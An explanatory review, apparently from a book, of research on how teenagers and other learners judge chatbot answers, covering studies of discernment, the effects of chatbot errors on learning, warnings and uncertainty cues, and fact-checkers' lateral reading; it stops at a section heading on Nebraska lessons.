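Pupils who have worked out a sum can check a chatbot's answer against their own, but science homework more often asks for an explanation, which can be true but not detailed enough to be useful. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) tested whether teenagers can tell such answers from useful ones. They gave six science problems to each of 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 and let them question ChatGPT freely. In the results, which the researchers revised in March 2026, pupils rated weak answers almost as favourably as good ones.

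### Six problems in an hour

The pupils came from four schools and worked on laptops in groups of ten. The problems were on paper, so nobody could paste them into the chatbot. Each problem followed the same steps:

1. The pupil read the problem and a suggested question for ChatGPT, which was either precise or vague.
2. The pupil rated their confidence in knowing the subject, and said whether the suggested question was a good one.
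3. The pupil asked ChatGPT that question or one of their own, and rated the reply from 1 to 3. A 1 meant that the reply gave no useful information, a 2 that it was general or incomplete, and a 3 that it gave the information the pupil needed.
4. The pupil could ask more questions, and then wrote an explanation of up to three sentences in their own words.

The researchers classed ChatGPT's replies as good if they clearly explained a mechanism or helped the pupil reason about the problem, and as weak if they were vague, circular or just isolated facts. Suppose a pupil asks why ice floats. "Because it is less dense than water" is true, but it doesn't explain why ice is less dense. A good reply would add that when water freezes, its molecules settle into a more open arrangement.

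The researchers rated the replies for depth and clarity but did not record whether each one was true. Their results therefore indicate how readily pupils accept a poor explanation, but not how often they miss a fabrication.

### Measuring whether pupils can tell answers apart

A pupil who likes every answer will accept all the good ones, so that share says little on its own. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), compares it with the share of weak answers the same pupil accepts:

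d′ = z(share of good answers accepted) − z(share of weak answers accepted)

The z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, counted in standard deviations. For example, 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Here are three imaginary pupils who each rate ten good answers and ten weak ones:

| Pupil | Good answers accepted | Weak answers accepted | Calculation | d′ |
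|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.84 − 0 | 0.84 |
| Ben | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.84 − 0.84 | 0 |
| Chloé | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 − (−0.84) | 0.84 |

Ben accepts as many good answers as Amina, but only because he accepts most answers of any kind. Chloé is much more suspicious than Amina but equally good at telling good answers from bad ones, so the two have the same d′. Shares of 0% and 100% have no finite z, so researchers adjust them slightly before calculating d′.

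### What the pupils accepted

The French pupils were much like Ben, accepting 75.9% of the good replies and 71.4% of the weak ones. Their average d′ was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 (calculated from the published spread), so the average pupil was probably well below Amina's level. Pupils were not clearly better at judging the suggested questions, with an average d′ of 0.19 (p = 0.08).

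However, Abdelghani and colleagues counted a reply as accepted if the pupil gave it a 2 or a 3. A 2 meant "general or incomplete", which is close to the researchers' own description of a weak reply. The 71.4% therefore includes some pupils who judged a weak reply correctly by giving it a 2. If the researchers used the same cut-off for d′, as seems likely, the value of 0.07 may understate how well pupils could tell replies apart.

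Pupils' behaviour after reading a reply is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the rating scale. The 63 pupils sent ChatGPT 400 questions, one for each of their 378 problems plus 22 follow-ups. Only 14 pupils asked a follow-up, so the other 49 took the first reply to every problem and started writing. Some may have been short of time, since they had about ten minutes per problem.

Pupils also used about three quarters of the suggested questions they had judged to be poor. Writing their own would not have helped much, because pupils' own questions produced a good reply 39% of the time, compared with 31% for the vague suggestions and 84% for the precise ones.

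Of the pupils' explanations, 51% were clear, accurate and deep enough to count as correct. The paper describes this as chance level, but nobody could write half of these explanations correctly by guessing. The study also cannot show whether ChatGPT helped, because no comparison group did the problems with a textbook, a search engine or no aid. No adults took part, so it cannot show that teenagers are worse at this than adults.

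The pupils used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the study first appeared. A newer model would probably give fuller replies to vague questions, leaving pupils with fewer weak answers to catch. But *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of science problems with 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, most of whom had the newer GPT-4o mini. The 40 pupils who received no training scored an average of 10.3 out of 20, again about half. So the modest results in the first study were probably not due to GPT-3.5 alone.

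### Attitudes, confidence and self-regulation

Abdelghani and colleagues also found that pupils with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at judging both the suggested questions and the replies. Pupils who reported regulating their own learning more, for example by checking their progress and changing their approach, were somewhat better at judging the questions (r = 0.30), but the researchers reported no such link for the replies. Pupils who said they knew more about the subject were worse at judging the replies.

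For the last result, the researchers asked pupils whether they were "not at all", "a bit" or "very" confident about knowing the subject. They did not test what pupils knew, so the result does not necessarily contradict the idea that prior knowledge protects children from poor answers, though it seems to.

Two pupils could both be very confident about electricity even though one understands circuits and the other believes that a bulb uses up the current. If ChatGPT tells them that current flows from the battery to the bulb and makes it light up, the first pupil may find this useful because she fills in the rest herself, and the second because it doesn't conflict with his mistake. They would give the same ratings, but a short quiz beforehand would have shown which of them understood circuits.

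Abdelghani and colleagues conclude that knowing the subject did not help pupils judge ChatGPT's answers, but their data show only that pupils who felt knowledgeable were no better at it. In the Hatfield robot study, by contrast, each pupil did the sum first, and those who got it right were much better at judging the robot's answers.

Even the link with confidence is uncertain. It only just passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.042), and the researchers could compare nine questionnaire measures with three kinds of behaviour, so one or two results would be expected to pass by chance. Each pupil's score was also based on only six or seven replies, so much of the difference between pupils may have been due to luck.

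When Clerc and colleagues looked again in their larger sample, neither pupils' views of AI nor their reported self-regulation reliably predicted how they used the chatbot or how well they did. For *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, Zhou (2026) interviewed 21 Chinese pupils aged 15 to 18 about using AI in science. They often began by trusting answers that sounded fluent and authoritative, and only then looked for inconsistencies or compared the answers with other sources. Zhou lists prior knowledge among the things that shaped this process but did not test what the pupils knew, so the role of prior knowledge remains an open question.

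The other 76 pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. After using a vague suggestion, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the untrained group. Their judgements of whether replies were correct also depended more on whether the question had been precise. Which classes got the workshop depended on timetables, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

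Even the untrained pupils asked follow-ups far more often than those in the first study, possibly because the procedure included an optional follow-up step. If so, the first study may show what pupils do without a reminder to ask again, rather than what they are capable of.

### When the answers are actually false

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested more directly whether pupils can spot false answers. The researchers showed 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 and 19 eight maths puzzles meant for pupils about five years younger, each with an answer that GPT-4o had actually given. Four of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had picked wrong answers that looked trustworthy at first. For each puzzle, the pupil could use ChatGPT's answer or reject it and choose from four others.

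Pupils accepted 52% of the wrong answers and 71.5% of the right ones, a d′ of about 0.5, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Maths may be easier to judge than science explanations, because a puzzle has one right answer that a pupil can try to work out.

Pupils who rejected a wrong answer usually did not know the right one. They rejected 69 wrong answers but then solved the puzzle only 22 times, or 32%. Random guessing among the four remaining options would have given 25%. Many pupils probably sensed that something was wrong but could not correct it. That is still useful if it leads a pupil to check other sources, but pupils had none to check in this experiment.

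Half of the pupils had first read a text, about four minutes long, that explained how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. The others read only a short introduction to ChatGPT.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ from these averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction (17 pupils) | 81% | 56% | 0.73 |
| Full text (19 pupils) | 63% | 49% | 0.37 |

The pupils who read the full text rejected answers more readily, which made them more like Chloé, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The fall in acceptance of right answers was statistically significant, while the smaller fall for wrong answers could be due to chance. With so few pupils, the d′ values are rough, so the lower one does not establish that the text made their judgement worse. But a teacher who counted only rejected wrong answers would have thought the text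 helped a little and missed the larger fall in acceptance of right answers.

These pupils were at the end of their schooling, and only ten of the 72 schools that Puppart and Aru invited took part. The result may not hold for 14-year-olds, let alone younger children.

### What teenagers notice on web pages

A study of web pages gives some idea of how judgement changes during the teenage years. In *Trust issues*, Brown and Gummerum (2025) compared 153 British pupils aged 11 to 16 with 222 people aged 16 to 20. Everyone read two pairs of pages, on octopus intelligence and antibiotic resistance. In each pair, one page was accurate and the other contained four errors, which were typing mistakes in one pair and factual errors in the other. Participants then answered four questions that the two pages answered differently, so someone choosing at random would take two answers from the accurate page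 on average.

Only the older group used the accurate page more often than chance, and only when the errors were factual. Even then, they took an average of 2.4 to 2.6 of the four answers from it. A warm-up exercise in judging true and false headlines made no clear difference to which page people relied on.

Brown and Gummerum then told everyone there might be errors and asked them to click on any they saw. On average, the younger group found about 2.2 of the four typing mistakes but only one of the four factual errors. About half of them found no factual errors. The older group found 1.7 typing mistakes and 1.2 factual errors, so they did only slightly better on facts, although the younger group had read simpler versions of the pages.

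Chatbots still make factual errors, but they rarely make the typing mistakes that younger teenagers notice most easily. Caleb, the 9-year-old who expected AI to make spelling mistakes, would be looking for the wrong kind of error.

When Brown and Gummerum asked participants how they had chosen between the pages, more than 60% did not mention accuracy. Many talked about layout, colour or how easy a page was to read. Those who did mention accuracy took more answers from the accurate page. This may show that thinking about accuracy helps, but the participants answered after the error-spotting exercise, which could have made them think of accuracy.

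### What teenagers do after a bad answer

Teenagers who regularly use chatbots come across answers they recognise as wrong. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, interviewed 15 pupils in Shanghai, and 14 had received unsatisfactory answers. One said that chatbots had invented references while helping with an essay. The pupils were 16 to 19, although the study calls them middle-school students.

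Few of the fourteen-year-olds gave up on the chatbot, and many blamed the way they had used it and reworded the question. One said that if she was unsure of a question and the chatbot's answer differed from hers, "I'll definitely believe it." Most said they understood AI fairly well, but when the interviewers asked how it works, they could only describe what it does, such as chatting or answering questions.

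Pupils are sometimes right to blame their question for a poor answer. In the French study, precise questions got good replies nearly three times as often as vague ones, so a pupil who receives a vague explanation should probably ask again more precisely. Rewording is much less likely to help when the chatbot has made something up. If it has no information about when the village school opened, it may answer a better-phrased question with another invented year. A pupil who thinks the first answer was her own fault may trust the second one more because she thinks she has corrected her mistake. She would do better to look for the date somewhere else.

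*Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education* (2026) reports on lessons in which 45 upper secondary pupils used GPT-4o. Before the lessons, 42 of them believed it was truthful and never made mistakes. Afterwards, the pupils were considerably worried about whether they could trust it. Worry might make them check more, but it could also make them reject correct answers, as the Estonian pupils did.

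Distrust doesn't always lead to checking, either. For *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*, Yap, Orben and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15 at three schools. They found that 39% said they did not trust AI's answers at all, but 47.5% said they never verified them. Boys were more likely than girls to trust the answers, but also to check them almost always (12% compared with 7%).

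These figures are hard to interpret because about a quarter of the pupils said they never used AI, and some of them may have ticked "not at all" for trust and "never" for checking because the questions did not apply to them. Pupils who distrust chatbots may also ignore their answers and so have no need to check them. The pupils most at risk are those who believe the answers and do not check them, but Yap and colleagues did not report how many there were.

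Some teenagers understand that an answer can sound more certain than it should. In the chatbot-building workshops run by Ozturk and colleagues, one middle-school pupil built a bot meant to be wrong and turned its confidence "way up". The same pupil gave a second bot, meant for schoolwork, medium confidence so that it would accept correction. The high-school pupils, of whom there were only 15, set their bots to be more open about their limits than the younger pupils did.

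## What chatbot errors do to learning, and whether warnings help

A pupil who accepts a false answer may forget it by the next day or build on it in the next lesson. Two experiments from 2025 tested how errors affect learning, and their results seem to disagree. In one, learners whose chatbot made mistakes got about half as many practice problems right as those whose chatbot made none. In the other, learners whose maths feedback was wrong every time still learned more than those who got no feedback.

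### Errors that most learners missed

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic the learner was studying. They put it on a website like those of online course providers. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. Li's (2025) dissertation, *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, describes the wider project as research on adults.

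Participants worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help, use an online textbook or search the web. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports. Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors.

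The experiment paid participants to report mistakes, which gave them more reason to check answers than children doing homework usually have. But the planted errors concerned what the problems tested. A real chatbot also makes mistakes that don't affect the exercise, so it would probably lower scores by less.

Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which gives beginners little protection. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to search for information, similarly found that those who trusted it more did worse when its first answer was wrong.

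Li and colleagues also found that people who had used chatbots less, and people whose first language was not English, were less likely to report errors. Errors lowered practice scores most among women and among people with little prior knowledge of statistics. The finding about prior knowledge supports the idea that fabricated answers are more dangerous to people who know less about a subject, and it comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew which answers were false. Children looking up a new subject are beginners too, but the experiment cannot show whether they would do worse than adult beginners.

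The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, the design was quasi-experimental, which usually means that the researchers did not assign everyone to groups purely at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Second, practice accuracy partly measures copying. Someone who applies a false rule while it is on the screen will get the problem wrong, but may not remember the rule a week later. However, Li and colleagues report that undetected errors harmed both learning outcomes and participants' belief in their own ability. A learner who keeps failing because the chatbot gave her a false rule may conclude that she is bad at statistics.

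Li suggests that pupils first learn a concept without chatbots and use them later, for example when revising for a test. This fits the result on prior knowledge, although the experiment did not compare early with late use.

### Feedback that was wrong every time

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports the apparently contrary result. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, and each learner did twelve maths problems on an online tutoring platform. Three groups received feedback written by a language model. The feedback was always correct for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third. The fourth group received no feedback. The researchers' summary does not give the learners' ages, so these results cannot count as evidence about children.

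Learners whose feedback was always correct or always wrong improved significantly between the first test and the last, and both groups improved more than learners who got no feedback. Steinbach and colleagues report no such improvement for learners whose feedback was wrong half the time. Learners whose feedback was always wrong were more confused and spent longer on the problems than those who got none. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the errors and learned from the extra effort of working out what was wrong.

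Other results partly support this explanation. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. But prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much people learned. If noticing errors causes the learning, people who notice more errors should learn more, unless they had less left to learn.

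It is unclear whether learners found the wrong feedback useful, because Steinbach and colleagues give contradictory accounts of the ratings. They first write that the group with wholly wrong feedback rated its feedback more useful than the other two groups rated theirs, and then that usefulness ratings fell as errors increased.

The group given half-wrong feedback may have learned something that the experiment was too small to detect. With four groups of about 63 people, it could reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation. The final test also repeated the questions from the first one. This does not explain the differences between groups, since all four saw the same questions again, but some of the improvement may not carry over to new problems.

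### How the two results may fit together

Li and colleagues compared a faulty chatbot with an accurate one, while Steinbach and colleagues mainly compared faulty feedback with no feedback. Both results could be true, because a poor tutor could be much worse than a good tutor and still better than no tutor.

The learners also saw the errors at different stages. Feedback normally comes after an attempt, so Steinbach and colleagues' learners had their own answer to compare with it. So did the English primary pupils, who did each sum before hearing a robot's answer. Li and colleagues' participants could ask the chatbot before trying anything themselves.

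The frequency of errors may matter too. Suppose a learner has a 15% chance of noticing any particular error, independent of the others. A learner who encounters only one error will probably miss it, but one who encounters twelve has an 86% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.85¹²). That learner may then examine everything else more carefully, as the young children did in the zorpie game after hearing false animal facts.

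But with six errors the chance is still 62%, so this calculation does not explain why half-wrong feedback seemed to help so little. Half-wrong feedback may be harder to use because someone who finds one mistake among several good explanations still has to judge each of the others, whereas feedback that is always wrong can all be distrusted. Current chatbots are closer to the statistics chatbot than to feedback that is always wrong, because most of what they write is accurate and people therefore don't expect a mistake.

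Some errors are also harder to notice than others. A pupil will probably move on if a tutor tells her that a wrong answer is correct, whereas being told that a correct answer is wrong gives her a reason to go over it again. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on feedback in statistics teaching, reports that Li and Hsu (2023) found that wrongly approving an answer does particular harm because learners are less likely to detect the error. Li and Hsu also describe older experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people false feedback on simple tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, and found that they were less likely to master the task.

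Children may meet this less noticeable kind of error fairly often. For *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), researchers observed children asking Google's Gemini for help in a classroom while they programmed in Scratch, a language made of coloured blocks. The researchers coded 1,170 items from the tutor's side of the conversations:

| What the tutor did | Items |
|---|---|
| Missed a mistake that was there | 371 |
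| Identified a mistake correctly | 151 |
| Hinted vaguely at a mistake | 33 |
| Pointed out a mistake that did not exist | 48 |
| No mistake was present or under discussion | 567 |

Gemini missed the child's mistake in two thirds of the 555 items that contained one. It missed real mistakes nearly eight times as often as it invented them. The two-thirds figure may overstate how many separate mistakes it missed, since a block left in the wrong place could count again with each new reply. Still, a child who hears that the blocks are now in the right order has little reason to check them again.

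Errors can also cluster on particular tasks. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a check of model-written feedback on a mock statistics exam, found one to five pieces of faulty feedback on most tasks but more than 30 on each of two others. A learner could therefore come to rely on the feedback after several topics where it is sound, then reach a topic where it is often wrong.

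### Wrong answers or ready-made answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on chatbots and school learning. The researchers tested nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils in grades 9 to 11, roughly 14 to 17 years old, in the autumn of 2023. Teachers went over a maths topic they had already taught, and pupils then practised it. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, a tutor version that gave hints, or no AI. Each pupil did four 90-minute sessions, each on a different topic, and took a test without AI afterwards.

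| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Later test compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative changes. If pupils without AI had averaged 30 marks out of 100 in practice, chatbot users would have averaged about 44 and tutor users about 68. On the later test, a 17% reduction would bring an average of 60 marks down to about 50.

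The ordinary chatbot solved only about half of the problems correctly. According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, its arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time and its method 42% of the time. Practice scores could still rise because pupils could not have solved many of the problems alone.

It is tempting to blame the lower test scores on these errors, but the experiment cannot show that they were the cause. The researchers had supplied the tutor version with the correct solutions, so it made few errors, and had also told it to give hints instead of answers. The two chatbots therefore differed in both accuracy and how much work they left to the pupil:

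| | Mostly correct | Often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over answers | Not tested | Ordinary chatbot |
| Gives hints | Tutor version | Not tested |

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot may have scored lower because they learned faulty methods, because they copied answers without practising, or both. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing a chatbot that gave only correct answers. If its users did just as badly on the later test, that would show that a chatbot can harm learning without making errors. If they did as well as pupils without AI, errors would probably be the main cause.

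Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe the chatbot as a "crutch". The pupils' messages support this explanation, since they often simply asked for the answer. Someone who copies a solution without reading the method can hardly learn a wrong method from it. But other pupils may have studied the explanations, and a chatbot that gave a faulty method 42% of the time could have been quite harmful to them. Errors may even have reduced the damage by making some pupils stop and think, as Steinbach and colleagues' learners seem to have done.

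Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those who used the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the test. A school that asks pupils whether a chatbot helps them learn could therefore get a misleading answer.

Chatbots have become much more accurate at school maths since 2023. In a trial of Google's LearnLM in British classrooms, human tutors read the model's messages before pupils saw them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that the tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 messages, or 0.1%. One gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. The tutors may have missed other errors, but the rate is still far lower than in the Turkish experiment, where the chatbot was wrong half the time. If someone repeated that experiment today, any harm from errors would probably be smaller, but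 pupils could still copy the answers.

### Assistants that tell and assistants that ask

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, a month-long study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people decide whether news headlines with pictures were real or made by AI. The study comes closer to isolating the effect of being handed answers, because its chatbot was nearly always right. The researchers first tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. The participants were mostly from the United States and Britain, and this was not a study of children.

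Participants first judged an item themselves and then discussed it with the chatbot for up to nine rounds. If they were wrong, the chatbot looked up evidence on the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. If they were right, it reinforced their view. Afterwards, they judged new items without help.

Participants were 21% more accurate when they used the chatbot. Their accuracy on new items without it was about 15 percentage points lower in the fourth week than before the study, although roughly a quarter of them felt they were improving. If the chatbot caused this decline, its mistakes are very unlikely to have been the reason.

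However, everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group. Participants may have become bored and tried less hard. The researchers divided the remaining 49 items among three phases, and those in the last phase may have been harder. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a month of accurate corrections did not make people better at judging news, but weaker evidence that it made them worse.

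Danry told MIT News, for *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at helping people learn to judge for themselves. But the researchers used a single persuasive chatbot and did not compare a telling assistant with an asking one. They searched its conversations for features associated with better independent judgement later. Guided questions were one, even though they sometimes slowed people down at the time. However, people who think hard about a picture may also draw more questions from a chatbot, so the questions may not have caused the improvement.

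*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested questioning more directly, with encouraging results. The researchers built a tutor into the feedback on practice problems. When learners made a mistake, it asked questions to guide them to the correction. Learners resolved 64% of their errors with its help, although the researchers had expected this approach to take much longer and bring no benefit. The researchers concluded that this kind of tutor can make practice motivating and effective. Adding only a personalised explanation to the standard one did not measurably improve learning.

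But learners can refuse to answer questions. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined nine collections of tutoring conversations and found that students in real use often bypassed the steps a tutor tried to lead them through. The tutor in *Turning Errors into Successes* may have worked better because it was part of the exercise instead of an optional chat window beside it.

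A tutor that asks questions also has to notice the mistake first. Gemini missed most of the children's mistakes in Scratch, so it could not have asked useful questions about them.

### Warning pupils that a tutor can make mistakes

Companies often put a short notice near a chatbot's answers saying that it can make mistakes. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested such a notice in a study of 252 seventh-graders, aged 12 and 13, at a secondary school in Tokyo. The pupils practised simultaneous equations with a computer tutor in which a cartoon fox gave hints and feedback.

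Three times during the practice, a pop-up window showed each group a message. One group read, "Maddox can make mistakes, so be careful to read his messages thoughtfully" and was told to think critically about his guidance. The other group read only, "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!" Maddox's messages never contained mistakes, because the researchers had written them in advance without using a language model.

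The warned pupils asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.02). They made about as many errors (0.49 per step compared with 0.46) and did not spend significantly more time on each step. The result for hints is somewhat fragile, since the researchers tested three outcomes and it would narrowly miss significance after the usual correction for multiple tests.

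The extra hints are hard to interpret. Pupils may have wanted to check one message against another, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. Some may have clicked for more hints until they had the answer. Unlike the other message, the warning also mentioned mistakes and told pupils to think critically, and either part could have caused the effect.

Asking Maddox for another hint is also a poor way to check what he says, although it did no harm here because all of his hints were correct. The pupils had no other source within the tutor, so the experiment could not show whether the warning would have led them to consult a textbook or a teacher.

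The experiment also cannot show whether warned pupils catch more mistakes, because Maddox made none. It cannot show whether they learned more either, because cancelled classes meant that many pupils missed the final test and the researchers did not report the scores. At most, it shows that a short notice can change what 12-year-olds do for two lessons.

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings alongside real chatbot errors, but with university students. In the study, 199 computing students in Canada answered a hard database question on their own, then revised their answers with a tutor based on GPT-4. The tutor often explained the question badly. After using it, students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. General distrust of chatbots did not protect the students,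 who had initially rated chatbots' accuracy and reliability at an average of 3.15 out of 7.

For some of the students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check it. Of those students, 42% left their original answer unchanged, compared with 36% of the others. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and Bo and colleagues conclude only that such reminders "may" reduce reliance on wrong advice. Some students also felt that checking the tutor's accuracy should not be their responsibility, and a reminder is unlikely to change their minds.

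### Answers that sound unsure, and shorter answers

A developer can also change the chatbot's replies instead of adding a notice. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up to the statistics experiment that tried this. One version of the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, and another gave shorter replies. Like the first study, the follow-up was quasi-experimental.

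Learners were less likely to adopt wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded unsure, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Li and colleagues recommend making the signal of uncertainty more credible. They also recommend finding ways to keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot, which suggests that some stopped without putting the same effort into learning another way.

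A chatbot that always sounds unsure is badly calibrated, and its warnings don't help a pupil decide which answers to check. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets ten wrong. If it adds "I may be mistaken" to every answer, a pupil who takes this seriously has to check all 100. If it adds the phrase to only 20 answers, including eight of the wrong ones, she can catch those eight by checking just the 20. She would still miss the other two, and might trust them more because they had no warning.

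Constant doubt may therefore make people more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, the Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT's limits rejected more of its correct answers.

Even when a chatbot expresses doubt selectively, the effect depends on how the reader understands its words. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) summarises research by Mayank Kejriwal, which found that chatbots use "likely" to mean about an 80% chance, while people take it to mean about 65%. A developer might avoid this mismatch by using numbers, but a ten-year-old may not know what to do with "65% sure". A message such as "I couldn't find this, so ask a librarian" would be more useful.

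Shorter replies helped learners detect reasoning errors, perhaps because a faulty step is easier to see in a short reply than in a long one. But they did not lead learners to consult other sources more often. This limits their value against fabrication, because an invented date contains no faulty reasoning to notice.

### Showing a passage instead of an explanation

A pupil who doubts an answer can ask the chatbot to explain it, or can look at the text it came from. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared these two kinds of help. Their participants, who were not children, read answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles written for the general public. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants had to decide which ones, using one of three aids:

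- the full article
- the three paragraphs from the article that best matched the answer
- an explanation of the answer by a language model

The wrong answers were plausible. One article about the capercaillie, a large woodland bird, listed changes in spring weather and predators such as pine martens among the threats to it. The false answer listed logging, road traffic and wild pigs instead.

Participants judged answers faster with the three paragraphs than with the whole article, and about as accurately. Those who read the explanations also saved time, but they accepted more of the answers, caught fewer of the errors, and remained confident in their judgements. Irons and colleagues found some signs that the full article may help more when answers are complicated.

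The explanations may have been more misleading than usual because the researchers told the model to justify whatever answer it was given. Even so, it sometimes explained that the answer was wrong. A model told to look for mistakes might have helped more. But a pupil who asks "Why is that true?" is also asking for a justification, and may get a convincing one for a false statement. "Which sentence on the page says that?" is a better question, if the pupil then opens the page and finds the sentence.

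The three paragraphs worked in this experiment because the article was always correct. A pupil who finds the relevant sentence on an unfamiliar website still has to check whether the website is reliable.

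## Teaching pupils to check a source by leaving it

Professional fact-checkers usually leave an unfamiliar website, often within half a minute, and search for what others have written about it instead of looking for signs of reliability on the page, such as an author's name or a list of references. Researchers call this lateral reading, because the reader moves across browser tabs rather than down the page. High-school pupils who had lessons in it got better at judging websites, although many still made mistakes. It is much less clear how well the method works on a chatbot's answer, which has no author to look up.

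### How fact-checkers judge a website

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed 45 people thinking aloud as they judged live websites: ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates, and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. Participants could click on anything and search anywhere.

In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional body of children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has a few hundred members, split from the Academy in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, participants judged an article on minimumwage.com, which presents itself as a project of a nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and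 hotels created both the site and the institute.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before leaving the College's page (those who left) | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Average score for judging the College, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time needed to trace it (those who did) | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

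Two of the historians and nine of the students never left the College's page. Seven historians commented on the references at the bottom of its article, and several took them as a reason to trust it. Sixty per cent of the students thought the College was the more reliable of the two organisations.

One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds and read about the organisation on Wikipedia. When he returned to the article just over a minute later, he recognised that its advice to schools not to single out any group referred to pupils who are more likely to be bullied, such as gay children. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

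Leaving the page doesn't help much if the search goes badly. One historian typed "minimum wage.com" with a space in the middle, got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating, and gave up.

The study included only ten fact-checkers, and the researchers chose websites with hidden backers, which lateral reading is especially good at exposing. The study is good evidence of what experts do, but its youngest participants were 18, so it doesn't show whether children can learn to do the same.

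### Three questions instead of a checklist

Wineburg's research group, then at Stanford and now called the Digital Inquiry Group, built lessons on the fact-checkers' habits. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral reading*, list the three questions that guided them:

- Who is behind the information?
- What is the evidence?
- What do other sources say?

The first question saves the most work. A pupil who learns that restaurant lobbyists pay for a website on the minimum wage has a reason to doubt everything on it without checking any of its figures.

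Many schools and libraries have instead given pupils a checklist of features, such as a named author, references, a professional design and an address ending in .org. The College's page would do well on such a list because it has a .org address, an official-looking logo, an article by a doctor and references to medical journals. None of this is hard to arrange. Andrews (2022) points out in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that anyone can register a .org address for a fee. NSTA, the American science teachers' association, adds that checklists don't teach pupils how much their search terms matter. For example, a search for "genetically modified organism" brings up more polarised material than one for "genetically engineered agriculture".

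Mike Caulfield, an American specialist in online information, put similar habits into a routine called SIFT. The reader stops before reading on, investigates who is behind the page, finds better coverage elsewhere, and traces each claim to its origin. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can You Tell Me?* as a way to make lateral reading practical in everyday searches. Finding better coverage is the most useful step for a child with a chatbot's answer, because it starts from the claim. A pupil who finds a good museum page about Roman baths can use that page instead of the chatbot's answer.

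### Six lessons in Nebraska
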